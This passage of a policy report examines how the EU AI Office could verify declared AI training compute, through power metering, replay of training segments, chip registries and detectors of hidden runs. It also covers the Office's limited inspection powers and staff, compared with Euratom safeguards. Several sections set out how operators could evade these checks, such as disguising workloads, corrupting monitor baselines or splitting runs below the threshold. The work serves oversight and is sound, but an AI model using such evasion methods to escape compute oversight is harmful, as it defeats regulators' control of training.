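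Cloud companies already keep these records on a commercial scale. The American executive order of 2023 showed that a government can require them to report large training runs, but Ansari notes that nobody tested whether such reports stay accurate when a customer tries to mislead. A customer might also split a run across several cloud companies, so that none of them sees all of it. The records are less independent if the cloud company and the model's developer belong to the same corporate group.

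The AI Office cannot demand these records directly from a cloud company, so the voluntary scheme Erben and colleagues suggest is attractive. A provider would ask its cloud company to confirm the chip-hours, and would submit the confirmation as evidence. This would mostly help honest providers, but a provider's refusal to ask would also be informative.

### What an electricity meter can show

Electricity offers a check that does not depend on anyone's job logs. Suppose that each of the 10,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Over 29 days, or 696 hours, they use:

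10,000 × 1.4 kW × 696 h ≈ 9.7 million kWh, or 9.7 gigawatt-hours

A provider that claimed to have used only 3,000 such chips could account for 2.9 gigawatt-hours. If the meter showed 9.7 gigawatt-hours, the provider would have to explain the other 6.8. A reading of 5 gigawatt-hours would rule out the claim that all 10,000 chips ran at this power for the whole period.

The meter reading puts an upper limit on chip-hours, but it cannot show what the chips computed. They might have trained the declared model, trained a different one or run models for customers. Even if they only trained the declared model, the compute used would depend on their utilisation.

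Power draw is also a poor guide to utilisation. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run by the company Gensyn in which 48 H100s drew about half their maximum power on average but achieved only about 5% of their peak speed. A run at 40% of peak speed would have performed eight times as many operations per chip-hour while drawing at most about twice the power.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computation an operator could hide from a perfect meter. They assume that the declared work really ran, in the declared number format. Any hidden work then needs both energy and time on the chip:

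hidden operations ≤ the smaller of (unexplained energy ÷ energy per hidden operation) and (spare chip time × peak speed)

Some energy is always unexplained because the same operation can use different amounts. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. An inspector has to allow for the higher figure, so an operator whose operations use less energy has some left over. The chip's background power draw adds another 41 watts of uncertainty.

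In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do in the declared format during the period. This is an upper bound that may not be achievable, and it can exceed one because chips run faster at lower precision. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. They do not extend the result to a whole data centre, but if 0.41 applied to the cluster of 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could come to about 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, enough for a complete training run at the Act's threshold.

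An inspector could lower the upper bound from 1.16 to 0.34 by rerunning the declared work and measuring its energy use, but only if they also knew the chip's clock speed. No method of observing clock speed is ready for use, and without it the bound would stay at about one. Further assumptions, including one about the kind of work an operator would want to hide, reduce the bound to 0.059.

Energy records, where the provider can supply them, are most useful for catching large discrepancies in the number of chips or the length of a run.

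### Rerunning part of the training

An auditor can also check the computation itself. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system with three parts:

- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's parameters from the chip's memory.
- The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model.
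- Governments track chips through the supply chain, so that a developer cannot keep some of them out of sight.

Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the training transcript for each snapshot. To test a transcript, they would load one checkpoint, repeat the recorded training steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Each segment starts where the previous one ended, so a complete transcript covers training from the untrained model to the finished one, and inspectors could calculate the number of operations from the recorded steps.

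Inspectors can rerun a random sample of training segments rather than all of them. If a tenth of the segments are false, rerunning 44 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.9^44). If only one in a thousand is false, the chance falls to about 4%. A single false segment could stand in for a lot of missing training, so inspectors would also have to look for implausible jumps between checkpoints.

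Shavit described this as an unfinished design with open problems. A follow-up with Dami Choi and David Duvenaud, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), developed several tests of a transcript's authenticity, which could add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer must commit to its checkpoints by publishing a digital fingerprint of them. A random draw then decides which segments the verifier will rerun, so the developer cannot prepare only the segments it expects someone to check.

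Recent experiments have made replay more practical, though on a small scale. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tested it on the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model. Training took 363 seconds, and checking it afterwards took about 145 seconds, or 40% as long. That share should fall in longer runs if the verifier reruns a similar number of steps.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine occasional replay with a quick fingerprint of the model after every update. They tested this on training runs of models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a model at the top of that range, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The practical version of their system depends on the assumption that the developer cannot forge or alter a recording program running on its own machines. A regulator would want strong evidence for that assumption before relying on it.

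Rounding can also prevent an honest rerun from matching the original exactly. Computers round the result of almost every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips add in different orders. Donaghy and colleagues solved this by fixing the order of every operation, so anyone can rerun any step of their model's pre-training on other hardware, including some ordinary computers, and get exactly the same result.

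The largest of these trials trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens over almost a month. By the simple formula, it used about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/2,500 of the Act's threshold. The method made training take about five times as long. At that ratio, the 29-day run on 10,000 chips would take nearly five months, and no company would accept that delay for a compute check. Exact agreement matters for ruling out a few secretly added training examples, but a compute check probably doesn't need it, because rounding errors don't change the number of training steps.

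Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a rerun needs the model, the data and the code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests rerunning segments in a data centre that both sides trust. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its contents. Liu and Sharma consider these proofs usually too slow for training, citing a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed for models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up measurements of individual operations on synthetic data, so it does not show that anyone has proved a complete run of that size.

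Replay starts from a finished dataset, so it would also miss the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the Commission's cumulative figure includes. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, even a perfect replay would confirm less than half of the total, and the AI Office would need separate records for the rest.

### Reporting built into chips

Checking a reported figure would be simpler if chips counted their own operations, and to some extent they already do. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for operations, memory use and power. But chipmakers designed these counters for finding faults, and the operator's software can access them, so they would suit a regulator dealing with cooperative companies better than one that suspects fraud.

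Engineers have proposed more secure designs. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with its own compute allowance. Ten thousand of them would occupy less than 1% of an H100. Another puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors every instruction and data transfer. The separate processor is easier to protect but might slow the chip down, and nobody has published measurements of how much.

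Ansari cites an assessment that no working prototypes of on-chip metering exist, and an estimate that the leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop it. It would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies started at the beginning of 2027, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Shavit's parameter snapshots may be easier, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates them as one to five years away. Either way, older chips would remain in use, and many could not be upgraded.

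Even with a reliable counter, the AI Office would need job records to work out the legal figure. The counter would include evaluations, failed experiments and work for customers, which the Commission leaves out of training compute.

Equipment outside the chips might avoid some of the delay. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that a verifier can later check the record against the declared work. The design is still only schematic.

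### Finding a run that nobody declared

To find an undeclared training run, regulators would start with the companies that could have carried one out. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters and their owners, and require cloud companies to identify their largest customers. Chip sellers could also disclose large sales. Erben and colleagues consider this manageable because few organisations own enough chips for such a run, but most of the clusters and chip sellers are outside the EU.

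Such a map would miss relevant clusters if its size limit were too high. The American executive order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can reach the EU's threshold in 29 days, but it would have been only about a tenth of the size that had to be reported.

A company might also conceal a whole data centre. Satellite images, heat and electricity use can reveal large sites, but Erben and colleagues would use such monitoring only as a last resort, for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers, who could report a false figure or a hidden training run.

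Once a regulator knows where the chips are, it still has to find out whether any of them are training an undeclared model. Training leaves a recognisable pattern in a chip's power use, because the chip repeats a cycle of calculation followed by parameter updates. Several experiments in 2026 tried to detect this pattern.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, to tell training from other work. Their software was 98.2% accurate over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, in machines with at most eight chips. The method only works if the operator cannot tamper with the readings, and it was much less accurate for some workloads that the researchers had disguised.

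Highly accurate software can still raise many false alarms. The software wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. If one in every hundred workloads at a data centre were hidden training, about three-quarters of the alarms would be false.

An inspector's own sensor would be harder to fool. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models their software had not seen before. Detection was again weaker for some disguised training.

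In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) first recorded the work that the operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, this caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also found that if the first recording is corrupted, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm that would reveal the fault.

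A single meter for the whole data centre would be more practical than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which this approach detected at least 96% of large training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the simulated operator did try to hide a run, a day of readings still revealed it at least 87% of the time. In separate small-scale training tests, the most effective concealment increased the compute needed by a factor of about two or more.

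The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so an electricity bill would not be enough. Other equipment that switches on and off in a similar rhythm could also cause a false detection. Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data centre with many chips, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

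## What inspection capacity does the AI Office lack?

Many of these checks need someone inside the data centre, whether to fit a fast power meter or to compare the chips in the racks with a list. Officials can do this only if they have a legal right of entry and enough trained staff. For general-purpose AI models, the AI Office has no right to enter a provider's premises. It also has only a few dozen people working on AI safety, and they have many other duties.

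### No right of entry for models

The AI Office's powers over models do not include on-site inspection, in which officials have a legal right to enter premises, examine equipment and records, and question staff. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention entering a building, sealing a room or interviewing engineers at their place of work.

A provider could let officials into its buildings voluntarily. If it refused, the Commission would have no obvious basis for a fine, because Article 101's penalty for refusing access covers models, not buildings.

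The Commission seems to have only a weak argument for treating a visit to the machines hosting a model as a form of technical access. When EU legislators let officials enter private premises, they normally specify where the officials may go, what they may do there and which court can stop them. They did this for some AI systems in July 2026, but not for models.

### What the 2026 amendment added

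The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744) made the AI Office the sole supervisor of two groups of AI systems. A system is the finished product, such as a chatbot, and a model is the component that produces its answers. The first group is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, with exceptions that include systems used in critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

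For these systems, the new Article 75a gives the office a real power of inspection. According to the European Union's official text, its officials can:

- enter the operator's business premises, land or property in the EU
- examine and copy books, data and other records
- ask staff for explanations and record the answers
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires

If a company obstructs the inspectors, the national authority must help them, using the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission for an inspection. The judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. Article 101 has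 no daily penalty for model providers.

The inspection power does not extend to the rules on models. Article 75a ties it to the office's tasks under Article 75(1), which concern the two groups of systems. The rules for supervising models are in a different section of the Act. According to the amendment's recitals, the Commission's competence over models comes from Article 88, which the amendment does not change.

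An inspection of a chatbot would therefore have to concern the obligations that apply to the chatbot itself, such as the bans on certain practices and the duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine. The stricter rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. None of these obligations depends on how much compute was used to train the model.

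Inspectors might still come across compute records. Suppose they were investigating a chatbot and found a log showing that its model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, although the provider had never notified the Commission. Under Article 75a, the office may use what it collects only for the purpose of the AI Act, but the duty to notify is part of that Act, so the Commission could reasonably argue that it was free to follow up. It could not inspect a company in the hope of finding such a log, though, because it has to tell the company the subject and purpose of each inspection.

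Another limit is that officials may enter premises only within the EU, although the Act also binds providers outside it. If a company trains its models in Texas and has a sales office in Dublin, officials could visit the sales office but not the training site.

It is less clear whether the office may inspect rented data centres. Article 75a refers to the premises "of the operator concerned", which probably excludes a building that belongs to a cloud company. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, is broader and covers premises that a company uses for its business. But according to the amendment's recitals, the office may not use a general power to get around the limits of a more specific one.

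The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. Some of the procedure was still unsettled in November, when the institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* commented on draft rules about limitation periods and companies' access to the office's files. The right to inspect does not depend on those rules, but the office may prefer to have them in place before trying to fine anyone based on an inspection.

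### Inspections under other EU laws

The Commission has much wider rights of entry in other fields. Its competition officials have long made surprise visits to companies suspected of price-fixing. The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives it similar powers over online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) does so for the largest "gatekeeper" companies.

| Law | Premises that officials may enter | Seals | Questions to staff on site |
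|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models | None | No | No |
| AI Act, certain systems (Article 75a) | The operator's, in the EU | During the inspection | Yes |
| DSA, Article 69 | The platform's, and those of other businesses that may know about the suspected breach | During the inspection | Yes |
| DMA, Article 23 | Those of any company relevant to the Commission's task | During the inspection | Yes |
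| Competition law, Regulation 1/2003, Article 20 | Those of any company relevant to the investigation | During the inspection | Yes |
| Euratom Treaty, Article 81 | Any place where people deal with safeguarded material or equipment | Can stay on between visits | Yes |

The DSA is the most interesting comparison for compute because its inspection powers cover other businesses as well as the platform itself. A similar rule for AI models would let officials enter a cloud company's data centre to investigate one of its customers. Under the DSA and the DMA, inspectors can also demand explanations of a company's IT systems and algorithms. Article 20 of the competition regulation does not specifically mention IT systems or algorithms, though it lets inspectors ask staff about facts and documents related to the inspection.

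Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are all subject to at least one of these laws, so the Commission can already enter some of their European premises for other reasons. But this does not extend the AI Office's own powers. The recitals of the 2026 amendment say that information obtained under the DSA may be used to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, and vice versa.

Euratom inspectors make routine visits and don't need to suspect a violation first. Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty gives them access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need to apply safeguards. Competition officials normally need a suspicion before they enter a company, and a judge asked to authorise an AI Office inspection may also want to know what the office suspects.

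Inspections involve few formalities. According to Mildenstein's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the Commission consults a member state once, before an inspector's first assignment there, and the inspector must then show proof of authority. The state may send someone along, but that person must not delay the work. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission applies to the President of the Court of Justice, who must decide within three days.

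Seals also serve different purposes in competition and nuclear inspections. Competition officials seal an office overnight so that nobody removes documents before the search resumes, while nuclear inspectors seal a container so that nobody has to measure its contents again at the next visit if the seal is intact. If the AI Office had all the rights of a competition inspector over models, it could investigate a suspicious notification but would struggle to justify sealing a row of unused chips for six months.

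Euratom and AI Office inspectors can work only inside the EU. This limits Euratom less because the material it accounts for is also in the EU. The AI Office supervises models because companies sell them in the EU, but most of the large clusters that train them are elsewhere.

### How many people work on enforcement

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. The Commission had asked for 38 more posts to handle the new enforcement work, but those posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

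Other reports give slightly different numbers. Two days before Soares's report, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Both figures probably count the same unit, but on different dates or with different rules about vacancies and temporary staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that about 35 people worked on enforcement, which could refer to either team. A European Commission web page gives the whole office "more than 125" staff, most likely an older figure.

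According to all these sources, between 35 and 75 people do the work closest to enforcing the rules on models, depending on whether one counts one team or both. They do not spend all their time on it, because the same office also writes guidelines and, since this summer, has had to supervise AI systems.

The AI Office has grown quickly. In December 2024 it had only about 85 staff, around 30 of them implementing the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* by Axel Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament. Voss wanted more than 200 people working on the rules within a year. The office has since added about 60 staff in total.

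Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. If the Commission got all 38 new posts and assigned them all to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people, 50 short of that minimum.

Money is one reason the AI Office has difficulty hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written after the model rules took effect in August 2025, compares the office with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people had left the AI Office for the institute that year. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it could work like a start-up because it was free from much of the usual government bureaucracy.

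In the 2026 amendment, the European Union says in a recital that the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but it sets no number and leaves the matter to the normal budget process. Two other provisions could help more, though neither covers models. The office can recover its full costs, including staff, from companies that break the rules on AI systems, and it can ask national authorities to carry out inspections for it.

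### Euratom's inspectors in the field

Euratom has had its own inspectors since 1960, and they now cover several hundred installations. The Commission employs them directly, so they do not depend on the governments whose plants they visit.

Surprise visits are only a small part of their work. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, Mildenstein cites 82 inspections with no notice or at most 48 hours' notice in 2020, and 62 in 2021. Some of these took place at the IAEA's request and with its inspectors, and the pandemic may have affected both years. Most inspections are planned, because diverting material is technically difficult at many installations, such as power reactors. This implies that the totals were more than double these figures, or over 164 in 2020 and over 124 in 2021, and they were probably much higher.

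The AI Office has no equivalent figure for models because it has no right to make such visits. The gap in experience may be harder to close than the gap in numbers. A new inspector at Euratom joins people who know how to read a plant's records, where to put a camera and which excuses operators usually give. The AI Office would have to build such knowledge about data centres from nothing, and a background in cybersecurity would cover only part of it.

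How many inspectors it would need depends mainly on how often they would have to visit. Suppose a compute account covered 100 data centres in the EU, and two inspectors spent two days at each one once a year to count the chips:

100 sites × 2 inspectors × 2 days = 400 person-days

An annual count of chips would take 400 person-days, or four inspectors if each can spend 100 days a year in the field. It would show which chips exist but very little about their use, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s can complete a training run at the Act's threshold in 29 days. To monitor use through visits, the office would have to inspect about once a month. That would take 4,800 person-days a year, or 48 inspectors, which is more than the whole AI safety team. Even then, a company could try to schedule a run between two visits.

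### Whether a small office could manage

The AI Office probably does not need an inspectorate on Euratom's scale. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP included only 12 developers. Touzet therefore wants the office to concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. Most of what the office needs from them is digital, and an engineer can read a training log or test a model as effectively from Brussels as on site.

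The Commission's record under the DSA also supports this view. Christoph describes how the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. It made progress by requesting information, publishing preliminary findings and talking to the companies at length. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they made platforms take the rules more seriously. However, the DSA team had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience in competition cases.

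This approach is probably good enough for judging whether a model is dangerous, or whether the compute estimate in a notification is consistent with the provider's other records. A few dozen capable people could make both judgements for a dozen companies, or even thirty. They could bring in outside experts for the most specialised tests, if enough qualified ones are available.

It works much less well for checking whether the records match the equipment. A provider can send a list of 10,000 chips, but somebody has to check that the building does not contain 15,000. A live feed from a power meter is useful only if the meter measures the whole site, and a video tour shows only the rooms the operator chooses to show. Outside experts appointed by the Commission under Article 92 would not solve this problem, because they have no more right to enter a data centre than officials do.

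Undeclared clusters are even harder to inspect, because the office has no provider to ask for remote access. It would first need a lead, perhaps from a whistleblower or an electricity company, and then a way to check it on site. The rules on models don't give the office the legal right to make on-site checks in the EU. Outside the EU, it would need the owner's consent or another government's help, however many inspectors it had.

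## How closely do the notifications resemble Euratom's nuclear accounts?

The AI Office works mostly from documents that providers send it, whereas Euratom's inspectors can also check in person. But inspection is only one of the seven functions of a safeguards system, and the AI Act is closer to Euratom on some of the others.

| Function | Euratom | AI Act, for models | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
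| A defined unit | Grams, measured to international standards | FLOP, estimated to within 30% | Partly |
| A register of facilities | A declaration for every installation | None | Missing |
| Opening and closing inventories | A measured stocktaking every year | None | Missing |
| Reports of changes | Monthly reports, plus advance notice of larger transfers | One notification per model | Partly |
| Independent verification | Inspectors on site | Information requests and technical access to the model | Partly |
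| A conclusion | Nobody has diverted material from its declared use | The provider complies, and manages its model's risks | Different purpose |
| Sanctions | A warning, up to removal of the material | Fines, up to withdrawal of the model from the market | Close |

The two systems are most alike in their institutions. In both, the Commission supervises companies directly rather than through national governments, and a threshold determines which companies have heavier duties. The threshold is one effective kilogram under Euratom and 10^25 FLOP under the AI Act. Companies also have to keep the records behind their figures. Euratom operators keep theirs for as long as the material is on site and at least five years afterwards, while signatories of the AI Act's Code of Practice keep theirs for ten years after a model's release. The AI Act's sanctions are stronger in one way, because Euratom cannot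 fine anyone.

The AI notification most closely resembles a minor part of Euratom's safeguards system, the advance notice of a large shipment. Under the European Commission's safeguards regulation, an operator exporting more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material must tell the Commission at least eight working days before packing it. Both notices are single messages with a deadline, required when a quantity passes a threshold.

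Euratom's notification rule is harder to avoid. An operator must also give notice if its shipments to one country add up to more than one effective kilogram in any 12 months, so it cannot avoid giving notice by splitting a consignment. The AI Act counts each model's compute separately, so a company could train ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, or 9 × 10^25 in all, without having to notify the Commission.

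The sender and the recipient of a nuclear shipment within the EU also both report it, and the regulation calls any gap between their figures a "shipper/receiver difference". When an AI provider rents chips, the cloud company could provide a second record by reporting the chip-hours it supplied, but the AI Act does not require this.

### One notification or a running account

Over ten years, a nuclear plant's operator sends the Commission about 120 monthly reports for each material balance area, while an AI provider may send one notification for a model that stays on the market just as long.

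Nuclear operators have to report frequently, even when nothing has changed, so a missing report is itself a breach. The AI Office, by contrast, cannot tell whether a provider that sends no notification has trained nothing large, trained a large model for another market, or ignored its duty to notify.

A running account also needs a starting balance. When a country joins the EU, its nuclear operators have 30 days to declare everything they hold. They must also correct any report that later proves wrong. The AI Act has required neither an opening count of chips nor a correction when a planned training run grows.

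The notifications are adequate for supervising models, because an official can identify which models need a safety assessment from one message per model, as long as it arrives in time. But an official could not use them to work out what 100,000 chips did last year.

### What inspectors can measure again

An inspector who doubts last year's figure for a store of uranium can have the uranium weighed again. The computation used in a past training run can't be counted again, though it leaves behind logs, bills, saved checkpoints and the finished model. Rerunning part of the training is the closest equivalent to reweighing, and it works only if the developer kept the right files.

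The contrast is a little less sharp because Euratom's accounts also contain calculated figures. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and the operator calculates how much, partly from the power the reactor has generated. The regulation accepts this calculation when the spent fuel leaves the reactor. But the plutonium still exists and a reprocessing plant may measure it years later, whereas a compute estimate is never checked against a later measurement.

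Electricity is a better comparison than nuclear material here because, like compute, it is gone once used, and utilities still keep accounts of it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) explains that the power flowing into a branch of the grid has to equal the sum of the customers' readings, apart from small losses, so a gap points to an unmetered load. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. The utility, BC Hydro, compared readings across some 9,000 devices to estimate where the power was going, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

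An accounting system can cover something that leaves no stock if someone meters it continuously and at more than one point, but the AI Act does not require such metering.

What does last is the hardware. Because chips are separate items, a company's opening stock plus purchases, minus sales and scrapped chips, should match the number in its racks exactly. Ansari accordingly treats a chip registry as the counterpart of nuclear material accountancy. (One drawback is that chips are not radioactive, so detectors at a border will not find them.)

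An account of compute needs a count of the chips and a separate balance of how their computing time was used. A kilogram of plutonium still in its container has not gone into a bomb, but a chip still in its rack may have been used to serve customers in the spring and to train an undeclared model in the autumn.

### A compute balance

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares "sources of compute" with "uses of compute". Written like Euratom's material balance, with the chips' capacity on one side, the comparison becomes:

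usable chip capacity over a period = declared training + other declared use + idle time + unexplained remainder

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and that they achieve 40% utilisation. Over a year of 31.5 million seconds, their usable capacity is:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP

The company notifies the Commission of one training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is five times the Act's threshold, but it accounts for only 4% of the year's capacity, or about 15 days' work for the whole cluster. The other 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP would be enough for 120 runs at the threshold.

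Most of that capacity was probably used for ordinary business, such as serving customers, training smaller models and running experiments, but the AI Act provides very little of the information needed to confirm this.

| Term | In the example | What the AI Act supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Usable chip capacity | 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP | No count of a company's chips; chip-days for individual models, on request |
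| Declared training | 5 × 10^25 FLOP (4%) | The notification, if the model is for the EU market |
| Other declared use | Unknown | Training compute of smaller models, on request; inference compute for one sample task, on request |
| Idle time | Unknown | Nothing |
| Unexplained remainder | Up to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP (96%) | Nothing, because the other terms are missing |

Now suppose the company voluntarily shows that serving customers took 55% of the chips' time, that smaller models and experiments took 20%, and that the chips stood idle for 15%. Together with the notified run, these account for 94% of the time. The remaining 6% is equivalent to 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the notified run used.

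Whether this is alarming depends, as with missing plutonium, on how accurate the measurements are. The 30% margin on the notified figure alone amounts to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chips averaged 41% utilisation instead of 40%, the year's capacity would rise by 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for three runs at the threshold.

A single run at the threshold would use 0.8% of the cluster's yearly capacity. No compute balance today would be nearly as precise as a plutonium fuel plant's, which has a standard deviation of 0.5%. Even at that precision, a hidden run of this size would be only 1.6 standard deviations from zero, too little to prove anything.

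A run at the threshold would be much easier to notice in a monthly total than in an annual one, which is a good argument for copying Euratom's monthly reports. In one month the same cluster can perform about 10^26 FLOP, so the run would take up nearly 10% of the month's capacity. A company could still spread the run evenly over the year and keep it below 1% of every monthly balance.

Utilisation is the hardest number to pin down. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, it can be anything from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. One of the paper's three methods avoids measuring it. The inspector counts the hours the chips were active, assumes that the declared work ran efficiently, and works out how many hours it should have taken:

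chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

At 40% utilisation, the notified run took 35 million chip-hours. An inspector who assumed 60% would accept only 23 million of them, and an honest company would have to explain the other 12 million. The inspector has reason to be strict, because a company that had secretly reached 60% could have used those 12 million chip-hours for another run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The paper suggests basing the assumption on the best utilisation achievable in practice, and perhaps helping honest companies reach it.

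The paper's other two methods rely on the chips' power use or patterns of activity, and both still need considerable research.

The two sides of the balance must also count the same operations. The Commission's figure leaves out calculations that chips repeat to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. At that ratio, the run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example would have needed 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the utilisation figure included the repeats but the declaration did not, an honest company would appear to be hiding 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

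Idle time also needs evidence, because an operator could easily explain a gap by claiming that the chips were switched off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a secure processor monitoring each chip could confirm when that chip was idle or offline. For now, a regulator would have to rely on power readings and the operator's own logs.

### Territory and market

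A balance works only if both sides cover the same chips. Article 77 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* applies to nuclear material "in the territories of Member States", whoever owns it. If a foreign company controls a plant in the EU, the plant's local management must do the reporting. The AI Act instead covers models on the EU market, wherever their developers trained them.

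Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI compute, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*, so the Commission probably receives notifications mainly about training done outside Europe.

Suppose the EU had a perfect register of its own chips, with a combined capacity of 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP a year, and the year's notifications totalled 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Providers would seem to have used more compute than the EU's chips could supply, when they had actually trained most of their models in America. A run on European chips for a model sold only in Asia would cause the opposite error, because it would use capacity without appearing in any notification. To correct these errors, the Commission would need to know where each run took place, but it does not ask providers for this in its guidelines.

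There are good reasons for the AI Act to cover models trained outside the EU. These models can still harm people in the EU, and access to the European market gives the Commission leverage over companies in California that a purely territorial law would not. Euratom has no comparable leverage over a plutonium store in the United States. But the more training happens abroad, the less the notifications can show about computing capacity in Europe.

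### Declared use and product risk

The AI Act has no equivalent of Euratom's rule against diverting nuclear material from its declared use. A company may switch 10,000 chips from serving customers to training a new model without telling anyone, unless the model meets the conditions for notification.

A discrepancy would therefore have different legal consequences under the two systems. A nuclear operator must report any suspected loss of material, whatever the explanation. An AI company with 6% of its capacity unexplained would be in breach only if the gap concealed something the Act covers, such as a model above the threshold intended for the EU market. The AI Office could still use the gap as a lead.

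The two laws also differ in how they treat finished products. Safeguards can end once nuclear material is irrecoverable inside an ordinary product, such as an alloy or a ceramic. Much of the danger from AI arises after the product goes on sale, so providers of systemic-risk models must keep assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that the AI Act draws on product-safety risk management, unlike the many proposals that borrow from nuclear governance. The gaps in the table are therefore not really oversights, because legislators were not trying to build a compute account.

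Declared use gives less assurance for AI than for nuclear material. Fuel that stays in a power reactor is not in a weapon, whereas a chatbot that a company truthfully declared could later be used to plan a cyberattack. Checking the declaration would show how the company used its chips, but the AI Office would still have to evaluate the model.

### Is the nuclear model a good guide?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and found that most of those discussing an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. AI is a general-purpose technology controlled by private companies, it changes quickly, and governments disagree on how dangerous it is.

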